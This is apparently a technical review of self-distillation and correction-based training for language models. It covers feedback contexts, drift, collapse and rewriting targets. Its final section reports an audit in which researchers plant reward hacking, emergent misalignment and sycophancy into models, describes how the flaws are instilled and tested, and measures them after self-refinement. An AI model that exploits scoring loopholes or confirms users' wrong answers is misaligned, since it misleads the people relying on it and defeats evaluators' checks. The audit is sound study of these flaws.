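A refiner that writes minimal edits still needs the draft. In ReDraft, Zhang and colleagues tell the refiner to preserve the draft's valid content and correct the errors, so copying from the draft is useful here, although it spoils a self-teacher's scores. Without the draft, the refiner would write a new answer, perhaps in the expert's style, and lose the closeness to the policy that makes corrections attractive as targets.

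The refiner may also copy the draft's error. In *Return or Revise?*, the refiner often returned drafts unchanged. In one run, a trained decision rule sent it 74% of the drafts, and the answer changed for only 29% of them, though some were already correct. A verifier can reject a returned draft that still contains the error, but anchored token scores go into the update without that check.

### A verdict instead of a critique

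Song and colleagues replaced their critiques with a single sentence saying whether the previous answer was correct. They tested this on Knights and Knaves and on competition mathematics, both for training on corrections and for two-attempt GRPO. Critiques led to higher accuracy on first and second attempts, except on first attempts at Knights and Knaves under GRPO, where the two kinds of feedback did about equally well. They explain that without training on corrections, neither kind has much influence on the first attempt.

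The critiques came from a much larger model, so they could both point to the error and supply reasoning that the policy was unable to produce. The experiment doesn't separate these benefits, but it does show that a bare verdict is a poor substitute for a critique when the refiner hasn't been trained to use verdicts. SD-Zero's first phase provides that training.

### Critiques that follow the draft's steps

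Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, tested whether the form of a critique matters. Their policy, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote its drafts in numbered steps. A frozen 32-billion-parameter critic then read each draft and a reference solution, and wrote feedback.

1. It copies the draft's correct steps, keeping the same notation and wording.
2. At the first wrong step, it leaves out the policy's claim and writes the correct one in the same style.
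3. It continues from there to the right answer.

A self-teacher with this critique in its prompt scored the draft. Kara and Ersoy compared this method with GRPO and with a self-teacher that was given the reference solution instead of the critique. The table gives percentages on 30 test problems, with 12 answers to each.

| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the most common answer | Problems solved at least once |
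|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.72 | 26.67 | 76.67 |
| Self-teacher with reference solution | 30.56 | 43.33 | 86.67 |
| Self-teacher with step-aligned critique | 35.83 | 56.67 | 90.00 |

The critique beat GRPO by 16.11 points in average accuracy and the reference solution by 5.27. The smaller lead is only 19 answers out of 360, and Kara and Ersoy used the test problems to choose the best checkpoint for each measure. The critic had seen the reference solution, so the experiment compares showing the refiner that solution with showing it the same information rewritten by a larger model to fit the draft. The design is sensible for isolating the effect of fitting the information to the draft, though it is inefficient for training.

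The proposed explanation comes from the self-teacher's score for each token. With the reference solution in its prompt, the self-teacher gave negative scores to tokens throughout an entirely correct draft, because the reference solution took a different route and made different wording more likely. With the critique in its prompt, it gave positive scores along the correct steps and sharply negative scores just after an error.

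The scores depended heavily on how much of the draft the critic copied. When it quoted the wrong step before correcting it, almost all scores were positive, including those at the error. When it called a step correct without copying it, the scores for correct work turned negative. Copying up to the error and then replacing the wrong step gave the desired pattern. In the running example, the prompt would contain `range(1, n + 1)`, so copying would favor the plus sign.

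Kara and Ersoy suggest that *induction heads* cause this. These parts of a language model find an earlier occurrence of the current text and raise the probability of whatever followed it. The idea also fits Hübotter and colleagues' results. Their standard prompt already shows the self-teacher a successful draft as its own sample solution, so the harm probably comes from copying wrong drafts. But the evidence is suggestive at best, because the score patterns come from plots of individual drafts.

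### Predicting the result before training

Training a policy for every possible context takes a lot of compute. He, Sieber and Saponati (2026), in *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, propose a less compute-intensive test that measures the self-teacher's lead before training. The lead is the model's accuracy on a set of problems with the context minus its accuracy on the same problems without it.

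The experiments on LiveCodeBench tried six contexts for the refiner: nothing extra, general programming advice, error messages, hints taken from another draft's solution, the policy's own solution or its error messages, and another draft's solution with error messages. They compared the policy's gain in accuracy after 50 training steps with the initial lead $g$. The $R^2$ column gives the share of the variation in gains that a straight line explains.

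| Runs | Predicted gain | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, six contexts | $1.492g-0.003$ | 0.949 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, several contexts | $0.663g+0.004$ | 0.996 |
| Qwen3 from 0.6B to 8B, one context | $1.508g-0.016$ | 0.977 |

A lead of 10 points predicts a gain of about 15 points for Qwen3-8B and 7 for Olmo, so a developer would have to fit a new line for each model family. The fits also rest on few data points. For Olmo, the paper reports a correlation of 0.998 with a p-value of 0.043, which matches a fit to three data points, not six. The paper describes a check that leaves out one context at a time, but the $R^2$ values for that check are identical to those of the ordinary fit. He, Sieber and Saponati also excluded inconclusive runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, which they think may need different training settings.

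A straight line fits the four contexts in Hübotter and colleagues' table less well, explaining only about 56% of the variation. The sample solution gave the self-teacher the same lead with or without error messages, yet the trained policies differed by 5.7 points.

A larger test gave mixed results. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Zou, Penaloza and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 contexts across three Qwen3 models on tasks that require many actions. On AppWorld, the self-teacher's lead correlated strongly with the trained policy's performance (0.81 to 0.96). On ALFWorld, the correlations were 0.46, −0.10 and −0.56, and on a set of retail tasks they ranged from −0.06 to 0.71.

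Zou and colleagues trace the failures to leaked answers. On ALFWorld, a self-teacher could copy the last action of a successful run without taking the steps that led to it. On the retail tasks, it could take an answer from its context without making the required changes to the database. Such shortcuts change the self-teacher's measured success without showing the policy how to do the task. The lead may have worked better in the coding study because copying a sample solution produces a complete working program.

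They propose a measure that looks for pressure at the right places. A judge model first marks the mistaken steps in failed runs. For a step $j$ with tokens $T_j$, they then compute how far the context lowers the probabilities of the tokens that the policy wrote:

$$d_j=\frac{1}{|T_j|}\sum_{t\in T_j}\max\left(0,\;\log\frac{p_t(y_t)}{q_t(y_t)}\right)$$

Here $p_t$ and $q_t$ are again the policy's and the self-teacher's probabilities. A token that falls from 0.6 to 0.1 contributes 1.79, and one that becomes more probable contributes nothing. The measure subtracts the average at the same step number in all runs of the same task from each marked step's value, then averages the differences. A positive result means the context discourages mistakes more than it discourages other actions. The measure correlated positively with performance in all nine combinations of model and task, but the correlations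 ranged from 0.10 to 0.94, so it is sometimes of little use.

### From a full solution to the problem's category

Contexts can also differ in how much of the solution they give away. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026), Tian, Liu and colleagues used a large model to turn 29,434 reference solutions into three kinds of hint. One training problem is to put $2^{3009}$, $3^{2006}$ and $5^{1003}$ in order of size. The solution rewrites them as $8^{1003}$, $9^{1003}$ and $5^{1003}$, and compares 8, 9 and 5. The scores below are average percentages on three mathematics competitions.

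| Context | Content for this problem | Average tokens | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | The whole argument | 657 | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Named strategy | Use the power rule to get a common exponent | 39 | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| Framing | Find a form in which only one thing varies | 25 | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Category | Elementary algebra, ordering exponential terms | 18 | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
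| Answer only | The right option | 7 | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |
| Untrained model | – | – | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |

The full solution did best with the smallest model, and a shorter hint did best with the larger two. These scores come from single runs and use the best checkpoint for each competition. Tian and colleagues repeated the runs for the full solution and two of the hints, the framing and the category, with three random seeds. Averaged over all checkpoints, the two hints beat the full solution by about 1.0 point at 4B and by 0.5 and 0.6 points at 8B, and they were ahead with every seed. At 1.7B they were slightly behind. The advantage of hints is small but fairly well supported at the larger sizes. The named strategy's lead at 8B comes from a single run and needs repeating.

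Zou and colleagues found that larger changes to the initial model's probabilities went with better results in eight of their nine combinations. The full solution changed those probabilities most at every size, yet it gave the best policy only at 1.7B. One explanation they offer is that a small model needs the worked steps, while a larger one can reconstruct them and may do better without being tied to one derivation.

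It is surprising that an 18-token category helps as much as a 657-token solution. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason. In many of these experiments, the policy writes its drafts in a mode that answers directly, while the self-teacher scores them in a mode that reasons at length. The two would therefore disagree even if the self-teacher had no extra information, and the policy can learn from that disagreement.

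They trained Qwen3-1.7B this way with no reference, and its accuracy on problems like those in training rose by 1.80 points. A polished solution raised it by 3.10 points, the most of the six contexts they tried. Even the answer to a different problem raised it by 1.67 points. The polished solution's 1.30-point advantage over no reference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing six contexts. With another model, SmolLM3-3B, a complete reasoning trace added a clearer 2.0 points at an early checkpoint. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) also reports successful training with worked solutions to other problems.

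Tian and colleagues used the same pairing of modes, which may explain much of each context's gain over the untrained model, rather than the context itself. Kara and Ersoy also used this pairing, and it may account for part of their 16.11-point lead over GRPO. It doesn't account for the 5.27-point gap between two self-teachers, because both had this advantage.

The drafts matter as much as the reference. When Zhang, Chow and colleagues had the policy write its training drafts in the reasoning mode, training with the same references made models in both families worse instead of better. These drafts were also longer, so training covered only their openings, and the mode may not be the only cause.

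### Solutions that are wrong

If much of the benefit doesn't depend on the details of the reference, the reference may not have to be correct. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, using solutions from a larger model. They chose problems for which the larger model had produced both a correct and an incorrect solution, and trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on each kind. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

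| Training | With right solutions | With wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-teacher, problems with images | +3.69 | +2.98 |
| SFT, problems with images | +2.06 | +0.93 |
| Self-teacher, text problems | +1.95 | +1.95 |
| SFT, text problems | −5.65 | +0.56 |

On problems with images, wrong solutions reduced SFT's gain by more than half and the self-teacher's by about a fifth. The text results are harder to interpret. SFT did worse with right solutions than with wrong ones, so something other than correctness must have hurt its performance.

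Radevski and colleagues investigated why the self-teacher tolerated errors in the solutions it was shown by comparing the directions in which different contexts pushed the policy's token probabilities. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. On problems with images, the similarity was 0.77 between two correct solutions to the same problem, 0.72 between a correct and an incorrect one, and 0.34 between solutions to different problems. The incorrect solutions mostly contained sound reasoning, and their errors mainly affected the last few tokens of a draft. SFT trains the policy to copy those errors, whereas the self-teacher uses the solution only to judge what the policy wrote.

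The result doesn't extend to every kind of wrong context. The larger model could solve all of these problems at least some of the time, so its failures were probably near misses. Also, 69% of the drafts reached the length limit before giving an answer, so most had no wrong final answer that could mislead the refiner.

### Choosing a context

The evidence best supports giving a self-teacher feedback that identifies the error without quoting it and otherwise stays close to the draft's wording. Error messages do this without an extra model, but they exist mainly for code. Step-aligned critiques do the same for mathematics, but they require a capable critic for every draft. A refiner that writes corrections should have the draft in its prompt. The accuracy of any solution it is shown matters more than it does for a self-teacher, because the policy will imitate the corrections.

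The studies disagree most about how detailed the context should be. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, favors contexts of intermediate abstraction, which also worked best for Tian and colleagues' larger models. On Zou and colleagues' tasks, however, complete records of successful runs usually worked better than summaries and checklists. This may be because the tasks differ. A model that can apply the power rule can rebuild a derivation from a hint, but it can't deduce what an unfamiliar app's function will return. Even so, on all three of Zou and colleagues' sets of tasks, adding the expert's reasoning hurt the performance of a model that already reasoned at length. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise finds that the best context depends on the policy's ability.

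The effect of hints also depends on which model writes them. With one 4-billion-parameter model, Zou and colleagues found that results on ALFWorld differed by up to 36 points depending on which of two large models had written the hint. When the context was a record of a run instead, the difference was at most 3.2 points. Tian and colleagues' results were less sensitive to the hint writer. Shorter hints still beat the full solution for the 4B and 8B models when Qwen3-8B wrote the hints instead of a model with 397 billion parameters.

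A developer can test a few contexts on a small scale before committing to one. The self-teacher's lead is a reasonable way to screen them at first, if the self-teacher can't score well by taking a shortcut. The comparison should also include a policy trained with no reference, because a gain over the untrained model may come entirely from the difference in modes. None of these studies compared error messages, aligned critiques and graded hints on the same tasks with that control, so any ranking of them is still a guess.

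## Experiments on drift over the course of training

Most of the experiments so far used short runs, and some side effects of training take longer to appear. The policy's style can change, for instance if it stops expressing doubt about its own steps. The refiner can change too, because it often shares the policy's parameters. Stored corrections can also become outdated as the policy changes.

### Answers that express less doubt

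A model reasons differently when it can see the solution to a problem. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured the difference on 100 competition problems with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which normally reasons at length and solved these problems between an eighth and half of the time. They varied the context in the model's prompt and counted how often it used ten words that tend to express doubt, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check".

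| Context added to the problem | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per answer | Markers of doubt | Markers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Answer written with the full solution in view | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

When given the full solution, the model wrote one-seventh as many tokens and about one-twentieth as many markers of doubt. With the solution available, a model has little uncertainty to express, but the policy trained on its answers won't have the solution.

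Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by the information that the context $c$ gives about the right answer $y^*$:

$$I(y^*;c\mid x)=H(y^*\mid x)-H(y^*\mid x,c)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, so the formula measures how much uncertainty the context removes. The paper ranks the four contexts in the order shown in the table. The two middle contexts come from the full solution, so they can't contain more information than it does. The order of those two is an assumption, because the mathematics doesn't determine which contains more.

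They then fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct answers it had written without help, and separately on 800 correct answers written with the full solution in view. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Before training | SFT on unguided answers | SFT on guided answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.79 | 51.04 | 20.21 |
| AIME 2025 | 37.92 | 40.00 | 12.71 |
| AMC 2023 | 89.06 | 87.66 | 57.03 |
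| MATH500 | 92.19 | 90.93 | 65.52 |

All the targets were correct, so a verifier that checked final answers would have accepted both the harmful set and the harmless one. The guided answers were also about a sixth as long and may have skipped steps that the solution supplied, so this experiment alone doesn't show that the lack of doubt caused the decline. ReDraft also writes corrections with access to a solution, but without comparable losses, possibly because it edits the policy's own draft instead of starting afresh.

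Training on token scores had a similar effect. Kim and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model with SDPO on about 14,000 mathematics problems, with the self-teacher frozen at the initial policy. When the self-teacher saw full solutions, the policy lost about 40% of its initial score on AIME 2024 and about 15% on the easier AMC 2023. GRPO raised the AIME score from 54.7% to 56.0% and the AMC score from 89.3% to 91.1%. Removing the reasoning from the solutions made the loss smaller, but the policy still ended below its initial score. In reasoning mode, Qwen3-8B lost 12.1% of its initial score and Qwen3-1.7B lost 45.9%. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct also declined.

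The self-teacher discouraged expressions of doubt especially strongly. Its divergence from the policy on the various forms of the marker words was 1.9 to 6.8 times the average. Zhao and colleagues likewise measured large divergences on style words. To check that the policy hadn't just switched to other expressions, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 count every expression of uncertainty. The average per answer was 21.4 before training, 9.2 after SDPO and 24.4 after GRPO.

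One AIME problem illustrates the risk. The task is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the rows, read as numbers, add up to 999 and the columns add up to 99. The digits in each column must sum to 9, and those in the top row must sum to 8, which leaves 45 ways. The GRPO-trained model rechecked its conditions several times and answered 45. The SDPO-trained model derived both conditions but ignored the second when counting, and answered 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000.

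To test the effect of doubt more directly, Kim and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model with GRPO but changed the score $A_t$ of every marker word to

$$\tilde A_t=\min(A_t,\,-0.5).$$

Training therefore made these words less likely even in correct answers. The answers got shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. The prompt contained no solution, so this is good evidence that suppressing the words is harmful in itself. But it doesn't fully separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of writing shorter answers, and a word like "check" can also introduce a useful calculation. Penalizing ten equally common neutral words would help separate these effects.

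A companion paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, suggests why such words help. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) cut off wrong answers partway and had the model continue. When they inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" at the cut, about 15% of the failed attempts reached the right answer. Some would have recovered without the phrase, but when the cut came 90% of the way through, almost no attempts recovered without it. A model generates each token based on the text so far, so a written doubt can influence the rest of the answer.

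Most doubts are unnecessary, however. When four models trained to reason at length began a correction without a visible error, the reasoning they questioned was already right about three quarters of the time. Training could therefore remove much of the doubt without harm, if it removed only the unnecessary doubts.

Instructing the self-teacher to include as much uncertainty as possible lengthened guided answers from 1,873 to 3,098 tokens and increased their uncertainty markers from 8.8 to 31.4. Both figures were still far below those for unguided answers. Training with this prompt reduced the decline in accuracy only slightly.

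### Why shorter answers helped in chemistry

In Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, shorter answers coincided with higher accuracy. Across the science and tool-use tasks, SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. In chemistry with Olmo3-7B-Instruct, they were an eleventh as long. One GRPO answer to a chemistry question was 5,549 tokens long, contained "Wait" 25 times and the phrase "going in circles", and was wrong. SDPO's answer to the same question was 764 tokens long and correct.

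Kim and colleagues propose that *task coverage*, the range of problems in training and testing, explains the difference. The chemistry collection has 2,400 questions of only six main types, and the test questions come from the same types. The mathematics policy trained on thousands of varied problems and was then tested on different competitions. A policy trained repeatedly on the same kind of problem can learn a routine for it and has less need to check each step.

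To test this idea, they trained Qwen3-8B in its direct mode on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems and made the answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO on them. These results support the proposal with respect to learning the training problems.

On new problems from AIME 2024 and MATH500, SDPO did the most damage when the training set was smallest, so a broad training set can't be what makes the loss of doubt harmful. How much the test problems differ from the training problems seems to matter more, and a test limited to the same few problem types as the training data would not reveal the harm.

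The difficulty of the test probably matters too. After training on the full collection in direct mode, Qwen3-8B scored 73% on AMC 2023, up from 67%, with answers about half as long, but its score on the harder AIME 2024 fell from 25% to 23%. The chemistry experiments also differed in their four-option questions and, in the Olmo runs, their starting model. A cleaner test would be to train a policy on chemistry and then measure its performance in mathematics. Hübotter and colleagues found little loss on earlier skills after training on code, but their tests didn't cover competition mathematics.

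Average accuracy can also rise while variety falls. *One Symptom, Three Levers* cites an experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on single attempts from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. The policy's token entropy didn't reveal this loss, since it was higher than after GRPO.

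The choice of sample solutions may explain this. If 80% of a policy's successful drafts use one method and 20% use another, a randomly chosen success will usually use the common method. The self-teacher then usually scores the rarer method against a solution that doesn't use it, so the rarer method becomes even less common.

### Frozen, averaged and trust-region self-teachers

A self-teacher that uses the policy's current parameters takes on the policy's new habits and can reinforce them at the next update. In the coding experiment of Hübotter and colleagues, the four self-teachers had the same ranking by best accuracy as by average accuracy over the first 90 steps.

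| Self-teacher | Best accuracy (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy with feedback | 36.1 | 29.8 |
| Frozen initial policy with feedback | 48.8 | 44.4 |
| Moving average | 49.3 | 45.3 |
| Trust region | 50.6 | 45.6 |

The moving average is a slowly updated copy of the policy, whose parameters $\theta'$ follow the policy's parameters $\theta$:

$$\theta'\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\theta'+\alpha\,\theta,\qquad \alpha=0.01$$

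The trust region is the mixture of the current self-teacher $q_\theta$ and the frozen one $q_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which keeps the KL divergence from the frozen one within a set limit:

$$q(a)\propto q_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)^{1-\alpha}\,q_\theta(a)^{\alpha}$$

A larger $\alpha$ allows more movement. The moving average needs memory for another set of parameters, and the trust region needs an extra pass through the frozen model.

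With $\alpha=0.01$, the moving average and the trust region both keep the self-teacher close to its starting point. After 90 steps, the initial parameters still make up $0.99^{90}$, or 40%, of the moving average. In the trust region, if the frozen self-teacher gives a plus sign 50% and the current one gives it 99%, with a closing bracket as the only alternative, the combined probability of the plus sign is only 51%. The experiment is therefore better evidence for anchoring the self-teacher than for letting it improve. The best accuracies of the three stable methods have standard errors of 0.3 to 0.9 points, so their order is uncertain. The average accuracies give somewhat better support for a small advantage over freezing the self-teacher.

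In mathematics, Kim and colleagues found that a frozen self-teacher worked better than a moving average with $\alpha=0.05$, which shortened the answers more sharply and reduced accuracy more. They describe a feedback loop in which the policy becomes more confident, the self-teacher does too, and its scores then make the policy more confident still. With $\alpha=0.05$, the initial parameters' share of the moving average halves about every 14 steps, compared with 69 steps at the rate Hübotter and colleagues used. Kim and colleagues' self-teacher therefore moved five times as fast, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to.

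### Collapse in longer runs

A self-teacher that works well for 100 steps can still fail later. In *When Should the Teacher Move?*, Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions with different update schedules, first for 100 steps and then for 300. The self-teacher saw a successful draft from the same group if there was one. (*One Symptom, Three Levers* wrongly describes this comparison as having no privileged context.) The table gives percent accuracy on held-out questions.

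| Self-teacher | After 100 steps | Best in long run | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen initial policy | 69.7 | 73.8 | 72.5 |
| Moving average, $\alpha=0.04$ | 71.3 | 79.8 | 71.3 |
| New copy of the policy every 50 steps | 75.5 | 74.4 | 0.0 |
| New copy only after progress | – | 80.9 | 80.6 |

The schedule that scored highest at 100 steps scored zero at 300. In the main run, accuracy collapsed at step 189 and never recovered. With the same schedule, accuracy collapsed for all three random seeds in both chemistry (between steps 189 and 230) and biology (between steps 120 and 170). It did not collapse in physics or tool use.

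Guo and colleagues trace the chemistry collapse to step 150, when the program copied the policy during an unstable period. The self-teacher reinforced the instability, the policy began to repeat itself, and later copies preserved the damage. A moving average avoids a sudden failure because it absorbs only a fraction of a bad state at each step. But it lets changes accumulate, and the policy's entropy rose from about 0.7 to 3.0 during the long run.

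Their method, *Consolidation-Gated Teacher Refresh*, makes a new copy only when three conditions hold:

- At least 30 steps have passed since the last copy.
- The average reward over the last five steps is more than 0.05 above its level at the last copy.
- The longest answer in that window is less than 3.2 times the average length.

In chemistry, these conditions allowed copies at steps 45, 85 and 130, and none after that. When the researchers removed the reward condition, training collapsed at step 218. This supports their explanation, since that condition is meant to prevent copies at a bad moment.

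They also claim that complete freezing between copies is the main source of stability, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the short runs, copying every 3 steps gave 67.3%, while copying every 20 steps gave 62.9%. Copying every 2 steps did much worse, at 22.5%. Each result comes from one run, so chance may account for some of the irregularity.

The method also does not prevent gradual decline. In tool use, accuracy peaked at 64.3% and ended at 53.6%. In biology, it fell from 57.3% to 48.5%. The method still ended with higher accuracy than the moving average and the fixed schedule on both tasks, but a developer who kept only the final policy would have lost much of the improvement.

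Drift can also appear sooner than these step counts suggest, because steps differ in size. Guo and colleagues used 19,200 drafts in 300 steps, while Kim and colleagues used 204,800 in every 100 steps of training on mathematics. Kim and colleagues also repeated the OPSD experiment of Zhao and colleagues with Qwen3-1.7B, using a self-teacher in reasoning mode and a policy in direct mode. Accuracy rose at first, then declined steadily, so reporting only the best checkpoint would have hidden the decline.

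Another approach is to limit each update instead of the self-teacher's movement. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs*, use SFT on the policy's correct drafts and a self-teacher only for the incorrect ones. For each token, they limit the size of the gradient with respect to the policy's logits to

$$\rho=\sqrt{1-\sum_a p(a)^2},$$

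and reduce the limit further at high learning rates. If the policy gives two tokens 90% and 10%, the limit is 0.42, and if it gives each 50%, the limit is 0.71. They report more stable training as a result. But the limit is loosest where the policy is uncertain, and that is where Kim and colleagues found that markers of doubt tend to occur. SFT on correct drafts may preserve some of that doubt, while the limit alone offers it little protection.

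### Stored corrections and new ones

A developer who uses written corrections has to decide how often to replace them. ReDraft writes all its corrections before training, while STaR collects new rationales in every round. A stored correction may respond to a draft that the policy no longer writes. In the running example, once the policy reliably writes `n + 1`, it has nothing left to learn about the endpoint from the correction, but further SFT on the correction can still pull the policy back towards the rest of the old answer.

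New corrections address the policy's current mistakes in its current style. Generating them takes more compute than reusing old ones, but it takes less as the policy improves. With a 5% draft success rate and a 60% repair rate, each accepted target took about 3.1 generation passes. If 80% of drafts succeeded and the repair rate stayed the same, each target would take about 1.3 passes. However, 87% of those targets would be unedited drafts, so the new set would contain few corrections.

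Regeneration can also bring the refiner's drift into the data. If a refiner that shares the policy's parameters starts to leave out expressions of doubt, or to add clutter like the emojis in the Llama 3-8B replication, the next set of corrections will contain more of these faults. A stored set doesn't change, so a developer only has to inspect it once. One compromise is to have a frozen refiner correct new drafts. Its corrections respond to the current policy and its parameters can't deteriorate, but it can't improve either, and the policy's style may become less like the refiner's.

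In a coding experiment by Hübotter and colleagues, the policy learned more when the frozen self-teacher scored new drafts than when it supplied answers for SFT. This result favors new drafts, but the two methods also differ in their training signal, so either difference could explain the gain.

### Rewriting demonstrations to match the policy

Stored targets can also start out far from what the policy would write, especially when they come from experts. A model can rewrite them in its own words, but a rewrite that is probable when the prompt includes the expert's solution may still be improbable when the prompt contains only the question. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the rewriter to close this gap.

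The rewriter is a copy of the initial model $\pi_0$ with a small set of trainable parameters. GRPO gives it no reward if the final answer is wrong or a judge model finds the reasoning unsound. A valid rewrite $\tilde y$ earns a reward of 1, plus bonuses for differing in meaning from the other rewrites and for being probable without the solution. The second bonus depends on the average surprise per token:

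$$\ell(\tilde y)=-\frac{1}{|\tilde y|}\sum_t\log\pi_0(\tilde y_t\mid x,\tilde y_{<t})$$

A lower value earns a larger bonus. If a rewrite fails the checks when the final training set is built, the program uses the original solution.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 50,000 mathematics problems. They compared their method with SFT on the original solutions and with two earlier rewriting methods. In one, the model rewrites every solution, and in the other, *Mind the Gap*, it rewrites only the solutions to problems it can't solve. The table shows the changes in percentage points, averaged over the three models.

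| Training targets | Mathematics | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original solutions | +3.9 | −6.8 |
| Rewrites of all solutions | +1.8 | −4.5 |
| Rewrites after failed attempts | +2.0 | −4.6 |
| Rewrites from the trained rewriter | +3.6 | −2.1 |

The trained rewriter kept most of the gain in mathematics with less than a third of the loss elsewhere. The untrained rewriters also reduced the loss, but kept only about half of the gain. The methods didn't use equal resources, because training the rewriter took another 50,000 problems and a judge model.

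The measure of closeness can reward padding because it averages over tokens. If an answer of 100 tokens has an average surprise of 1.0, adding 100 predictable tokens with a surprise of 0.1 lowers the average to 0.55. The judge may not catch this padding, because it checks the reasoning but not whether every sentence is needed.

The measure also uses the initial model throughout, so the rewrites match the policy at the start of training and, like any other stored set, can become outdated as the policy changes. A developer could recompute the scores under the current policy and rewrite the targets that had become improbable, but Wang and colleagues rewrote the data only once in their experiments.

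### Evidence over many rounds

STaR's sixteen rounds on addition are the longest sequence of correction rounds described so far. Each round started fine-tuning from the original model, so changes could carry over between rounds only through the training data, not through the parameters. Meta repeated its main training process six times for Llama 3, but changed the data mixture each time.

Evidence from training on several tasks in succession is also mixed. *One Symptom, Three Levers* cites a study in which SDPO, trained on a sequence of tasks, learned each new one quickly and then collapsed, while reinforcement learning retained more. Hübotter and colleagues found slightly less forgetting with SDPO than with GRPO after training on a single task. The review notes this difference in the number of tasks but does not resolve the disagreement.

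None of these studies compares stored and regenerated corrections with the same refiner, verifier and tasks over many rounds. The tests of self-teachers cover a few hundred steps at most, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. That was long enough to show that copying every 50 steps fails, but a schedule that works for 300 steps may still fail later.

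## Audits of models with planted flaws

Some kinds of drift, like the emojis in the Llama 3-8B replication, are easy to spot by reading the corrections, but a growing tendency to agree with users or exploit loopholes is harder to find that way. Researchers can study such changes by training a known flaw into a model and measuring it before and after the model learns from its own answers. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, presented such an audit at the ICML conference in 2026.

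1. They fine-tune an ordinary model on examples that instil the flaw.
2. The flawed model drafts answers to new prompts (500 of them in one reward hacking example) and writes an improved version of each.
3. SFT trains the flawed model on the improved versions.
4. The same test measures the flaw before and after step 3.

They planted four flaws.

| Flaw | Training examples | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Answers that exploit loopholes in a task's scoring | 24 tasks with loopholes, such as a choice between graders |
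| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehavior that follows narrow training) | Risky financial advice | 56 open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world |
| Sycophancy | About 20 arithmetic problems in which the model confirms a user's right answer | Similar problems in which the user's answer is wrong |
| Spurious correlation | Restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambiance go with high ratings | Reviews in which they don't |

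The 108 flawed models came from only seven open models. Each flaw was planted five times, with different random seeds, in each of the five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and once in each of the two with 70 billion. The audit covered seven training methods, of which self-refinement is the closest to training on corrections. Africa and Mani report 602 runs in total, but their statistical tests include 682, apparently because the total includes 80 runs for two of the methods together and the tests include 80 for each.

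### Changes after self-refinement

The table shows the results for self-refinement. The averages come from the appendix's table of means and standard deviations, which covers about 25 runs per flaw on the smaller models. The rates before training are averages over the flawed models.

| Flaw | Rate before (%) | Average change (points) | Standard deviation | Runs in which the flaw declined | p-value |
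|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1 | −11.6 | 13.0 | 20 of 27 | 0.019 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0 | −5.3 | 5.9 | 21 of 27 | 0.006 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3 | +0.1 | 11.7 | 14 of 27 | 1.0 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6 | +7.8 | 16.8 | 6 of 27 | 0.006 |

The run counts come from the statistical tests in the appendix, which appear to include the two 70B runs as well. This would also explain why the main results section gives a smaller average reduction in reward hacking, 9.9 points. Reward hacking declined in 20 of the 25 runs on smaller models, so it declined in neither 70B run.

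The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if self-refinement were equally likely to raise or lower the flaw. Africa and Mani ran 28 such tests, one for each pair of method and flaw, so they lowered the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.0018. None of the self-refinement results is significant at that threshold. When they pooled all seven methods, sycophancy declined in only 43 of 174 runs, while reward hacking declined in 111 of 175 and emergent misalignment in 115 of 160. All three pooled results are significant.

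These tests treat the runs as independent, although many start from the same model. They also count a run with no change as one where the flaw didn't decline. A model that already confirms every wrong answer can't become more sycophantic, so unchanged runs could make the increase look more consistent than it is.

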